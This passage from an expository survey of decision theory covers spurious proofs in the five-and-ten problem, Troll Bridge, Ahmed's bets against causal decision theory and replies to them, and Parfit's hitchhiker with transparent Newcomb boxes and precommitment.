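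Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that needs no separate rule. Their program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. If it could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, and would take it. So no sound system can prove that the program will not take a particular act. This protection covers only the program's own choice, so the program can still give bad advice to the program that always returns "Low". This version also needs an oracle, and it can choose well only if there are proofs about what the good acts lead to. Such proofs may not exist in a world with real chance events.

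### Acting at random now and then

A program can't be certain that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. First, a program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same spurious argument about the case it considers 95% likely. Second, hardware failure is the wrong thing to imagine when considering an alternative. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged robot would do many other foolish things. If it goes left only for this reason, its choice isn't based on anything about the right path itself.

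A better source of uncertainty is deliberate exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with some small probability. An agent who plays many similar games this way will eventually learn how much she gets for taking each bill. She must be unable to predict when she will explore, or she could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about her ordinary choices. The drawback is that she sometimes takes the worse act on purpose.

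A less obvious problem arises when somebody else is predicting her. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable. But if she stole routinely, the interviewer would notice and not hire her. By exploring, she learns what happens when she does something unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when she does it reliably. The same problem affects systems that learn by trial and error.

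### Drawing the boundary from outside

An outside observer can easily solve the five-and-ten problem by replacing the agent's program within the world program, first with "take $5" and then with "take $10", and comparing the payoffs. This requires no proof about the agent, so the problem of spurious proofs doesn't arise. A CDT agent does something similar when she imagines intervening to set her act.

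But someone has to decide where to draw the boundary between the agent and the rest of the program. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the agent's code runs twice, once to settle what goes into box B and once to settle what the agent takes. Replacing only the second run leaves the contents of the box fixed, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and the agent should take both, as CDT recommends. Replacing both runs gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so the agent should take one, as FDT recommends. Choosing the boundary therefore requires answering the question on which CDT and FDT disagree.

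A reader of Slepnev's first post asked what the search for proofs adds to this simple method of substitution. Slepnev answered that the search can also detect a second program that provably returns the same act under another name. Without the search, someone has to find every copy by hand. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that finding them is easy when a copy may be in another programming language, or when an opponent matches the agent's act only 80% of the time. Even the agent's own act is hard to isolate, since it comes from a large number of transistors, which may overheat if she thinks too long. Demski and Garrabrant emphasise that an agent inside the world has no view of it in which her own place is left blank.

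### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (2019), a post in which Demski presents results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, further tests both the chicken rule and exploration. A program can cross a bridge safely for a payoff of 10 or go through the stream for a payoff of 0. If it crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and its formal system is inconsistent, meaning that the system proves a contradiction. The program takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, which protects it from the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. It can then reason as follows:

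1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and suppose that the program crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays at least 0.
3. The system has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the program does not cross. Since it does cross, and the system can prove that too, the system is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
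5. The system has now proved that if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing pays −10.

The program goes through the stream. Demski objects to its reasoning: it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed the bridge, but it is certain of an explosion, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the choice itself, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

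The program in a second version also chooses badly. It maximises expected utility and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of that rule. Suppose that, if the program crosses, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rule is the reason. A sensible estimate of the value of crossing is then 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10 = 9.99998. But an argument like the one above makes the program certain that crossing has a utility of −10. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion had a utility of only minus one millionth, because it does not weigh the risk at all.

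Exploration does not help, because it is also a dumb reason to cross and the troll can punish it. Demski adds that a program whose beliefs about mathematics improve over time could cross safely for years, earning 10 on each trip, until it found the proof and never crossed again. A program that learned only from its payoffs, without using logic, could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

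One reader replied that the program's reasoning is sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which it could do only if its logic were broken, so it should stay off the bridge. That inference would be reasonable for an onlooker who knew the code and saw the program start to cross, but it is less convincing as a way to choose. Demski compares the program to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madwoman would play it, when the move looks mad only because she has rejected it. She has to work out what the move leads to before she can say whether it is mad. He also likens the program to the EDT agent in the smoking lesion case, since both treat an act as evidence of a fault in themselves.

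Troll Bridge is contrived, and Demski does not expect to encounter one. He still thinks it puts theorists in a difficult position, because dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common. Trusting only conditionals with suitably short proofs does not help either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original, purely mathematical form of the problem, which Eisenstat devised to refute a proposal of that kind.

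### Reasoning from an impossible output

An FDT agent choosing between the two bills asks what would follow if her decision function returned "take $10". If she used "if" in the same sense as the program's proofs, the same spurious proofs could mislead her. FDT therefore needs another way to reason from an impossible output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of this, and they call the gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

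To get around this, they consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is possible. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the forecast in line with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function had behaved like the other one, and this brings back the impossible supposition.

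They reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. She only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, and people seem to handle such questions fairly well.

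The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who does not yet know what she will choose. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so supposing it false explores something that may be the case. If someone proved it, mathematicians could still suppose it false, but only to derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction they could derive anything. The five-and-ten program is in the same position as soon as it can prove its choice. The chicken rule in effect returns it to the position of not knowing. An FDT agent who knew her own output would need a way to draw some consequences from an impossible supposition without drawing the absurd ones, which mathematical practice does not obviously provide.

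Soares had been less confident two years earlier. He and Fallenstein wrote that if an algorithm returned something other than what it returns, some law of logic would have to fail, and nobody can say which one or what else would change. They were not sure that these questions are meaningful, and they thought it possible that no satisfactory theory exists.

Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) proposes a repair for Troll Bridge. When the program considers a hypothetical, the repair allows its expectation about the effects of crossing to differ from what it can derive from the statement that it crosses. The program disregards a derivation that concludes it is insane and keeps its initial expectation. The proof against crossing then fails, so the program can cross. This agrees with Demski's point about chess, but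 the repair depends on initial expectations that are sensible and come from something other than proof.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) starts from Löb's theorem, which holds in any logic of knowledge or belief that allows self-referring sentences and meets three conditions. The agent must know whatever follows from what she knows, know that she knows what she knows, and know everything the logic can prove. Standard logics of knowledge meet all three conditions and add that whatever is known is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent who reasons about herself in such a logic would know every statement, including the false ones. The paper presents two alternative logics that avoid this result and, it argues, still describe human-like knowledge and belief. If Löb's theorem fails in a program's logic, the argument for taking $5 fails at its fifth step. The program would still need a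 way to work out what taking the $5 would lead to once it knows it will take the $10.

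## Ahmed's bets: choosing when the past already settles the choice

A program that can read its own code can sometimes prove what it will do. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, so a similar proof exists in principle for every human choice. Nobody could write out such a proof, because it would require a complete description of the world at some earlier time. But people can still bet on what the past and the laws imply. Arif Ahmed devised two such bets as counterexamples to CDT, and neither involves a predictor.

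### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Billy tells her what P is: the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes Billy. She also believes that determinism is true and that she is choosing freely. Bet 1 is $9 better in both columns. Since she cannot affect the past, a CDT agent uses the same probability *p* for P when she evaluates either bet:

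Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

She therefore takes Bet 1, whatever *p* is. But anyone who takes Bet 1 is sure to lose $1, because the past did not cause them to take Bet 2, so P is false. Taking Bet 2 is sure to gain $1. Suzie can work this out before she chooses, and under EDT she should take Bet 2.

Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Ahmed then specifies P as the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. Suppose she is going to lower it and wonders what would have happened if she had raised it. On Lewis's account of such conditionals, the only change she imagines before the choice is a tiny violation of the laws, such as one extra neuron firing. The ancient state of the world is unchanged, so P is still true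 in that scenario, and she wins $10.

A bookie who kept offering these bets could take $1 each time from someone who raised her hand. Ahmed adds that raising her hand has the same payoffs as betting, at ten to one, that something will break the laws of nature in the next five minutes. He reports that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

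One way to deny this is to exclude the two outcomes that never occur and compare the remaining loss of $1 with the remaining gain of $1. Ahmed answers that CDT does not allow this exclusion. If Suzie thinks it 50% likely that she will lower her hand, she must also think P 50% likely, and CDT uses that probability when she evaluates raising her hand, so the $10 gets a weight of one half. Another way is to say that she influences the past by choosing. But then every act would influence all the ancient events that led to it, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation.

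The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that never errs, where many people are happy to take both boxes. Ahmed thinks his version is harder to dismiss, partly because opinion about it is less divided. It also requires less peculiar beliefs, since few sensible people think they have met an infallible predictor, but many think determinism is true.

He also describes a version without determinism. Suppose the laws make a proposition Q about the past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising is $2 better either way, but people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents. This is much like a Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, so a convinced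 two-boxer may not find it very troubling.

### How Billy settles the bet

Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition, and argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Ahmed's presentation of the case encourages people to choose Bet 2 for irrelevant reasons. On the first wording, P implies that Suzie will take Bet 2. She can make that false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2.

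Suzie's payoff may also depend on how Billy finds out who has won. He can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, but he can watch Suzie's hand. If he pays out based on what he sees, her payoff depends on her hand and not on the past, and CDT again tells her to lower it. The story about the bookie seems to invite this reading.

Even the phrase "the actual laws" can mislead. Schwarz imagines a bet that everything is just as it actually is. The bet seems impossible to lose, but a CDT agent who expects to take it can imagine winning by betting against it, because her bet would then differ from her actual one. The sentence "everything is just as it actually is" is trivially true when judged from within any world, but false of any imagined world that differs from the real one. Schwarz thinks readers of Ahmed's case may judge P in the first way while CDT evaluates it in the second.

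To avoid all this, Schwarz would replace P with a long list of the possible physical states of the ancient world that lead to Suzie lowering her hand, and replace the bets with two desires. Suzie badly wants the real state to be on the list, and she slightly enjoys raising her hand. The case now looks to him like an ordinary Newcomb problem, and he is inclined to say that she should raise her hand, though he admits his intuition is not strong. It is unclear how Ahmed's informants would have answered this version.

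### A bet on the laws

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed pairs the bet on the past with a bet on the laws, which Schwarz regards as the more serious challenge. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) uses a version in which the agent has good evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, according to which certain regularities are laws without exceptions. Someone asks her whether the theory is true. She must affirm or deny it, and she cares only about answering correctly. Obviously, she should affirm it.

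But suppose she evaluates her answers by holding the past fixed, as Lewis recommends:

| | Affirming the theory | Denying the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and she is going to affirm it | true | would have been true |
| The theory is true and she is going to deny it | would have been false | false |
| The theory is false | false | true |

In the first row, the theory and the past together imply that she affirms the theory. If she had denied it after the same past, one of the laws would have had an exception, so the theory would have been false and her denial true. The same reasoning applies to the second row. Denying the theory is therefore never worse than affirming it, and is better if the theory is false. So under CDT, she should deny the theory she believes unless she is certain of it.

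In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines her explaining this to a colleague, who is unlikely to be satisfied. She says that she does believe the theory, but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way of giving a true answer.

McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of these conditionals, if anything in a deterministic world were different now, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. Cian Dorr prefers to say that the past would have been different. A version of CDT based on his view recommends affirming the theory and taking Bet 2, as Ahmed wants.

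However, a bet can then exploit the variable past. Suppose God has told the agent that the ancient world was in one of the states that lead to her lowering her arm. She can agree by lowering her arm or disagree by raising it. With the laws held fixed, if she had raised her arm, the ancient world would have been in some other state, and she would have been right to disagree. So on this version of CDT she should raise her arm, contradicting God.

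Schwarz's last example is also a problem for EDT. The agent has strong evidence both for the laws and for the claim about the ancient state, and she accepts their conjunction by lowering her arm or rejects it by raising her arm. The conjunction implies that she lowers her arm, so if she raises it, the conjunction is false and her rejection is certain to be correct. If she lowers it, her acceptance is only very likely to be correct. According to EDT, she should therefore reject a conjunction for which she has excellent evidence.

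### Being able to do what the past rules out

Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together imply that Suzie lowers her hand. Lowering it may then seem to be her only option, because she cannot change the past or break the laws, and raising her hand is inconsistent with the two together.

Compatibilists, who think that people can be able to act otherwise even if determinism is true, reject this conclusion. Lewis defended their view in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). He argued that Suzie is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken, but that she is not able to do something that would itself break a law or cause something else to break one. If she had raised her hand, the violation would have been the earlier firing of a neuron, which raising her hand would not have caused. She therefore needs only the first ability to raise her hand.

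So Suzie is like Clara in the hospital ward, since her hand would go up if she were inclined to raise it. If determinism removed her option of raising it, everyone would have exactly one option at any time.

But even if raising her hand is an option, the agent still has to decide what it is worth. She would get the $10 only if the laws were violated, and she is certain they won't be. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that someone in this position may be able to do the act, but deny that she should give any weight to an outcome the act could have only if the laws were different.

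### Assigning values to contradictions

Toby Solomon has turned this difficulty into a general problem for CDT that does not depend on anyone's offering strange bets. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent who thinks that her choice may be predetermined has to consider states of the world such as "the past and the laws determine that I lower my hand".
2. Raising her hand in that state is a contradiction, so there is no sensible utility to give it.
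3. Her act does not influence which state obtains. By the reasoning that supports two-boxing, the state therefore keeps its probability when she evaluates raising her hand.
4. The sum for raising her hand now includes a positive probability multiplied by an undefined utility, so the total is undefined.

Hedden's proposal that options are decisions does not help, because the past can determine a decision as easily as a hand movement. Solomon sees three ways for causal decision theorists to avoid the problem.

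| Way out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Always assume that the present choice is not predetermined | The agent ignores any evidence that it is |
| Give the contradictory pairs of act and state zero probability | She gives up the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every case |
| Let outcomes that she knows to be impossible count towards an act's value | She gets Ahmed's cases wrong |

Lewis's version of CDT is most naturally read as taking the last of these. The imagined $10 is an outcome of this kind.

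James Joyce comes closer to assuming that the choice is open. He and Jordan Howard Sobel hold that Suzie does not face a real decision, so CDT cannot give her bad advice. Sobel argues that she cannot consistently think of both acts as open, but this argument seems to rule out all decisions in a deterministic world. On Joyce's more careful view, whether someone faces a real decision depends on how one describes the problem. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to consider only whether it will rain, and not whether the laws determine that she takes it, so she has a decision to make. Suzie has to consider what the laws determine, because her payoffs depend on it.

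Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about whether a choice is predetermined should stop it from being a choice. They also describe a case with three acts and three possible states, each of which determines that the agent will not do a certain one of the acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 (ruled out) | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 (ruled out) | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) |

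Every state leaves two acts open, so even Joyce should accept that there is a choice. Anyone who does A gets 0, and anyone who does B or C gets 10. Yet if the agent gives state 1 a probability above 10%, ordinary CDT values A at more than 10 and recommends it. This case is a good objection to the view that one must either count every outcome or give no advice.

### Leaving out the outcomes that break the laws

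Sandgren and Williamson propose "selective" causal decision theory. The agent first sets aside every combination of act and state that she knows would violate the laws. For each act, she then divides her probability among the remaining states in proportion to their original probabilities and calculates the act's expected utility as in CDT.

In their example, Simone can bet on a claim about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws determine that she does not bet. Under ordinary CDT, betting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90 at her present probability. On the selective theory, she sets aside winning the car, so betting is worth −$10, refusing is worth $0, and she refuses. A version of CDT that lets her revise her beliefs as she deliberates,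 as the traveller does in Death in Damascus, still leaves her indifferent, which seems wrong when betting is certain to lose.

For Suzie, the theory sets aside the $10 gain and the $10 loss, so she takes Bet 2. In a standard Newcomb problem, the player does not know that any of the four outcomes would violate the laws, so the selective theory sets nothing aside and, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

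Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that the proposal handles Ahmed's cases and allows for choice under determinism, but he doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Trouble might arise if a player is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast, because she is then certain that getting $1,001,000 would require a violation. The selective theory then seems to recommend taking one box, which Gibbard and Harper would not accept.

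It is also unclear how sure Suzie has to be that P determines her choice before she can set an outcome aside. Suppose she is only 99% confident. If certainty is required, she should go back to Bet 1, although she will almost certainly lose. If high confidence is enough, some threshold has to separate the outcomes that count from those that do not. Sandgren and Williamson also consider making knowledge the test, but do not choose among the three.

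### Kment's mixture of causal and evidential theory

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment argues instead that an agent should hold fixed all the facts her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. If those facts rule out an act, there is no way to do it while they stay fixed, so she should evaluate each act on the assumption that they leave it possible.

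In a deterministic world, they leave possible only the act that she will in fact do. Assuming that Bet 1 is possible therefore amounts to assuming that Suzie takes it, and she reaches the same verdict as an EDT agent. If the unaffected facts leave both acts open, the assumption changes nothing and she reasons as a CDT agent. When she is unsure, she averages the two:

U(*a*) = *d* × (EDT's value for *a*) + (1 − *d*) × (CDT's value for *a*)

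Here *d* is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does *a*, given that they leave *a* possible. She calculates EDT's value assuming that these facts determine whether she does *a*, and CDT's value assuming that they don't.

The formula has a consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, the player thinks she is as likely to take one box as two, and she thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty. Suppose these figures are the same whether or not her choice is predetermined.

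| Probability that the choice is predetermined | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1% | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

She should switch to one box once she thinks it more than about 0.2% likely that her choice is predetermined. Very few people can be about 99.8% confident that their choice is not predetermined. Kment presents his theory as a compromise, but with the usual payoffs it favours one-boxing for nearly everyone in this position.

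The theory also distinguishes sharply between determination and very high probability. If the past makes one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining it, the figures in the top row apply. If the player becomes certain that the past determines her act, the figures jump to those in the bottom row. Ahmed objected to a similar jump between nearly infallible and infallible predictors. Kment replies that the probabilities that matter, which are conditional on each act's being possible, also jump. This explains how the result arises, but a critic who finds the result implausible can reject the assumption behind it.

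Kment argues that the selective theory fails when a chance event leaves every outcome possible whichever act the agent chooses. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 40%. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 60%, so she should lower it. But winning and losing are each compatible with the laws whichever act she does, so on Kment's reading the selective theory sets neither outcome aside and implies that she should raise her hand.

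His own theory has an odd result about the laws. Suppose an agent has the following beliefs about a deterministic theory of physics:

- There is a 60% chance that the theory is true and determines that she denies it.
- There is a 10% chance that it is true and determines that she affirms it.
- There is a 30% chance that it is false and that her answer is still open.

When she evaluates affirming it, she leaves out the first possibility, and the theory then has only a 25% chance of being true. When she evaluates denying it, she leaves out the second, and the theory then has a one-third chance of being false. So she should deny a theory she thinks 70% likely, although she cares only about giving the true answer. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but readers who thought it obvious that one should affirm what one believes may not.

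### Elga's proof

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren offer separate repairs for the bet on the laws. Elga proves that no single theory can handle both kinds of case and still recommend two-boxing if it defines an act's value as its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it, as EDT and the main versions of CDT do.

He combines the bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about the past. The agent affirms a deterministic theory D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it. H says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. In the Newcomb problem, she badly wants H to be true and also slightly prefers not to raise her hand. She cannot influence H, so by the reasoning that supports two-boxing she should not raise it, however small that preference is. The proof then runs as follows:

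1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H is true. So, supposing that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
2. To prefer not raising her hand however little she gains by it, she must find H at least as probable supposing that she does not raise it as supposing that she does.
3. If H is true and she does not raise her hand, D is false. So, supposing that she does not raise it, the falsity of D is at least as probable as H.
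4. It follows that "D is false", supposing that she denies D, is at least as probable as "D is true", supposing that she affirms it.
5. In the bet on the laws, these probabilities are the values of denying and affirming D. So affirming D is not the better choice.

Anyone who wants the obvious answer about the laws must therefore give up either two-boxing about the past or the common form of these theories. Defenders of EDT give up two-boxing, and Kment does too in this case. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three assumptions attractive and does not say which to reject.

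Other defenders of CDT are more hopeful. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as predictors and denies that the agent must apply the same kind of causal supposition to the same initial beliefs in both problems. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, instead changes what the conditionals mean, so that neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Most people would say the same about raising a hand, but the account has to explain how the same laws, the same initial conditions and a different choice can all hold when together they are contradictory.

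### Control over an act and control over a function

FDT faces a similar puzzle about control. The output of an agent's decision function is a mathematical fact, and a natural objection is that nobody can control mathematical facts.

A defender of FDT can reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world has the same problem with her act, which follows from the past and the laws of nature, and she controls neither. If she still controls her act, this is presumably because the past leads to it through her deliberation. The function's output also depends on her deliberation. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of FDT, represents the decision-maker as a computational process. On that view, the agent decides by carrying out the calculation, not by trying to alter it from outside.

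She can even use Lewis's distinction. She is able to return a different output, and if she did, a mathematical truth would have been different, but she cannot change mathematics. A compatibilist who accepts this reasoning about the laws of nature cannot reject it for mathematics merely because mathematical facts are fixed.

The two cases still differ, because a world in which one extra neuron fires against the laws is consistent, and Lewis could say what happens in it, but nobody has described a consistent world in which a function returns something other than what it returns. CDT has this advantage only if it lets the laws or the past vary, since a different act is also a contradiction when both are fixed.

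FDT also needs the agent to control more than compatibilism requires. A compatibilist can say that Suzie controls her hand without saying that she controls the ancient events that led her to move it. Likewise, he can grant that a player in Newcomb's problem controls the result of her own reasoning but deny that she controls what the predictor's model of her returned yesterday.

How far this control extends also affects which of Suzie's bets an FDT agent should take. If P is a claim about what the ancient world and the laws imply, then those implications include the output of her decision function, so she can imagine P varying with that output and takes Bet 2. If P is Schwarz's list of physical states, it includes nothing about her function, and the state of the world in 10 million BC presumably stays the same whichever output she imagines. In that case FDT may recommend Bet 1. Yudkowsky and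 Soares give no general rule for deciding which facts depend on a function's output, so FDT does not clearly settle which bet she should take.

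## Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent boxes and blackmail: binding oneself or reliably acting

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the player does not know the forecast when she chooses. In other cases she learns it before choosing, and then it is harder to see why the forecast should affect her choice.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. The driver can tell that his promise is insincere and leaves him in the desert for the night.

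Yudkowsky and Soares use a starker version. The traveller is dying, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is in the city, should she pay?

Once in the city, the hitchhiker could thank the driver and walk past the cash machine. Refusing to pay is therefore an option for her, as leaving the ward is for Clara, even though hardly anyone who would refuse reaches the city.

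### How good the driver has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the driver correctly predicts whether the traveller would pay in the city, and suppose *q* is the same for travellers who would pay and those who would refuse. Let dying in the desert count as $0.

| | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller would pay | $999,000 | $0 |
| Traveller would refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 |

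Would pay: *q* × 999,000

Would refuse: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

Being a payer is better when 1,999,000*q* exceeds 1,000,000, or when *q* is above about 50.03%. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a payer can expect $989,010 and a refuser $10,000.

These sums compare policies, which are rules that assign an act to each thing the agent might observe, such as "if I reach the city, pay". They do not compare the acts open to a traveller already in the city. She survives whether or not she pays, and paying leaves her $1,000 poorer.

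The driver in this version judges whether the traveller is sincere, so the driver can predict payment only as well as the traveller can. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believed she would pay could get a free ride. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the traveller is clever enough to know what she would do.

### Transparent boxes

In 2006, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the player would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise she leaves box B empty, and the player can take the $1,000.

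| | Forecast: would leave box A | Forecast: would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Player would leave box A if both were full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Player would take both if both were full | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure is $1,000 higher than the matching figure for the hitchhiker, so the two problems have the same structure and the same threshold of 50.03%. With a 99% accurate predictor, a player who would leave box A can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for one who would take both boxes.

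Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. They suspect the framing is responsible, since death in the desert is vivid in one story and the money on the table in the other. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be cheating the person who saved her life. If keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to her, even a CDT agent will pay, and the case no longer tests CDT. To keep the problems parallel, we have to suppose she cares only about survival and money.

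On that assumption, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes when both are full. The CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and reasons that her choice cannot empty the box. The EDT agent would have taken only box B if she could not see inside it, because one-boxing would have been good evidence that it held a million. Because she can see the million, her choice provides no further evidence about whether it is there. For the same reasons, both agents refuse to pay the driver.

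Noonan's argument against two-boxing in the standard problem, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, does not seem to carry over to transparent boxes. In the standard problem, a player who has decided to take both boxes expects only $1,000. Noonan thinks she can justify her choice only by the aim of getting more than she *would* get by taking one box. He suggests that this aim justifies an act only if, together with her beliefs, it gives her an aim about what she will actually have. A player who can see the million already has an aim of that kind, to leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

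FDT recommends leaving box A behind and paying the driver. The player asks what would follow if her decision function, given the sight of two full boxes, returned "take both". The predictor worked out what this function returns for that same input, so the predictor would have forecast two-boxing and left box B empty, and the player would probably not be looking at two full boxes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the hitchhiker in the same way: the traveller's decision function determines both her act and the driver's forecast. It is enough that the driver's reasoning takes into account how the traveller decides, even if the driver reasons differently.

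So an FDT agent imagines an empty box while she looks at a full one, though she does not doubt that it is full. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, she uses what she sees to select which output of her function to evaluate, namely the one for "both boxes full", but she does not hold the full box fixed when she imagines a different output. This feature is called updatelessness. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the original definition of FDT as combining updatelessness with an alternative notion of causality.

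Because of how the EDT agent reacts to a full box, she can expect $990,000 if box B is opaque but only $11,000 if it is transparent. Before the game, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 to have somebody cover it. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But that principle assumes that nobody else responds to what she would do with the information. The predictor does respond to this, so covering the box changes the forecast.

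### Two ways to be trusted

A traveller who would otherwise refuse to pay can still get a ride if she precommits, which means taking a step in advance that removes a later option or makes it worse for her. In the desert, she might instruct her bank to send the driver $1,000 when she arrives, with no right to cancel. Refusing is then no longer an option in the city. Or she might sign a contract with a $5,000 penalty for not paying. She could still refuse, but it would cost her more than paying.

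CDT and EDT agents would both sign. If the driver's forecasts remain 99% accurate, signing raises the traveller's expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 to be able to sign. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the same result for transparent boxes, where both kinds of agent would bind themselves not to take box A.

A CDT agent would bind herself only before the prediction is made, because binding helps only if it influences what the predictor expects. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. If offered the chance in advance, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would not prevent the cancer. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions, although CDT treats them alike once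 the agent is choosing.

An FDT agent needs no contract to make her pay. She pays when she reaches the city, even though she is able to refuse. This requires no preparation, and it works even if she had never heard of the problem before the driver judged whether she would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a large practical advantage, since precommitment takes foresight and often money.

Binding oneself has the advantage that other people can check it more easily. Almost any driver can read a contract, but only a very good judge of people can tell that a stranger will pay when nothing forces her to. An FDT agent who met an ordinary suspicious driver might therefore have to sign a contract like everybody else. Overseers face the same difficulty when they release an AI system based on a forecast of how it will behave, as a later section discusses.

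### Whether an agent should act as if she were bound

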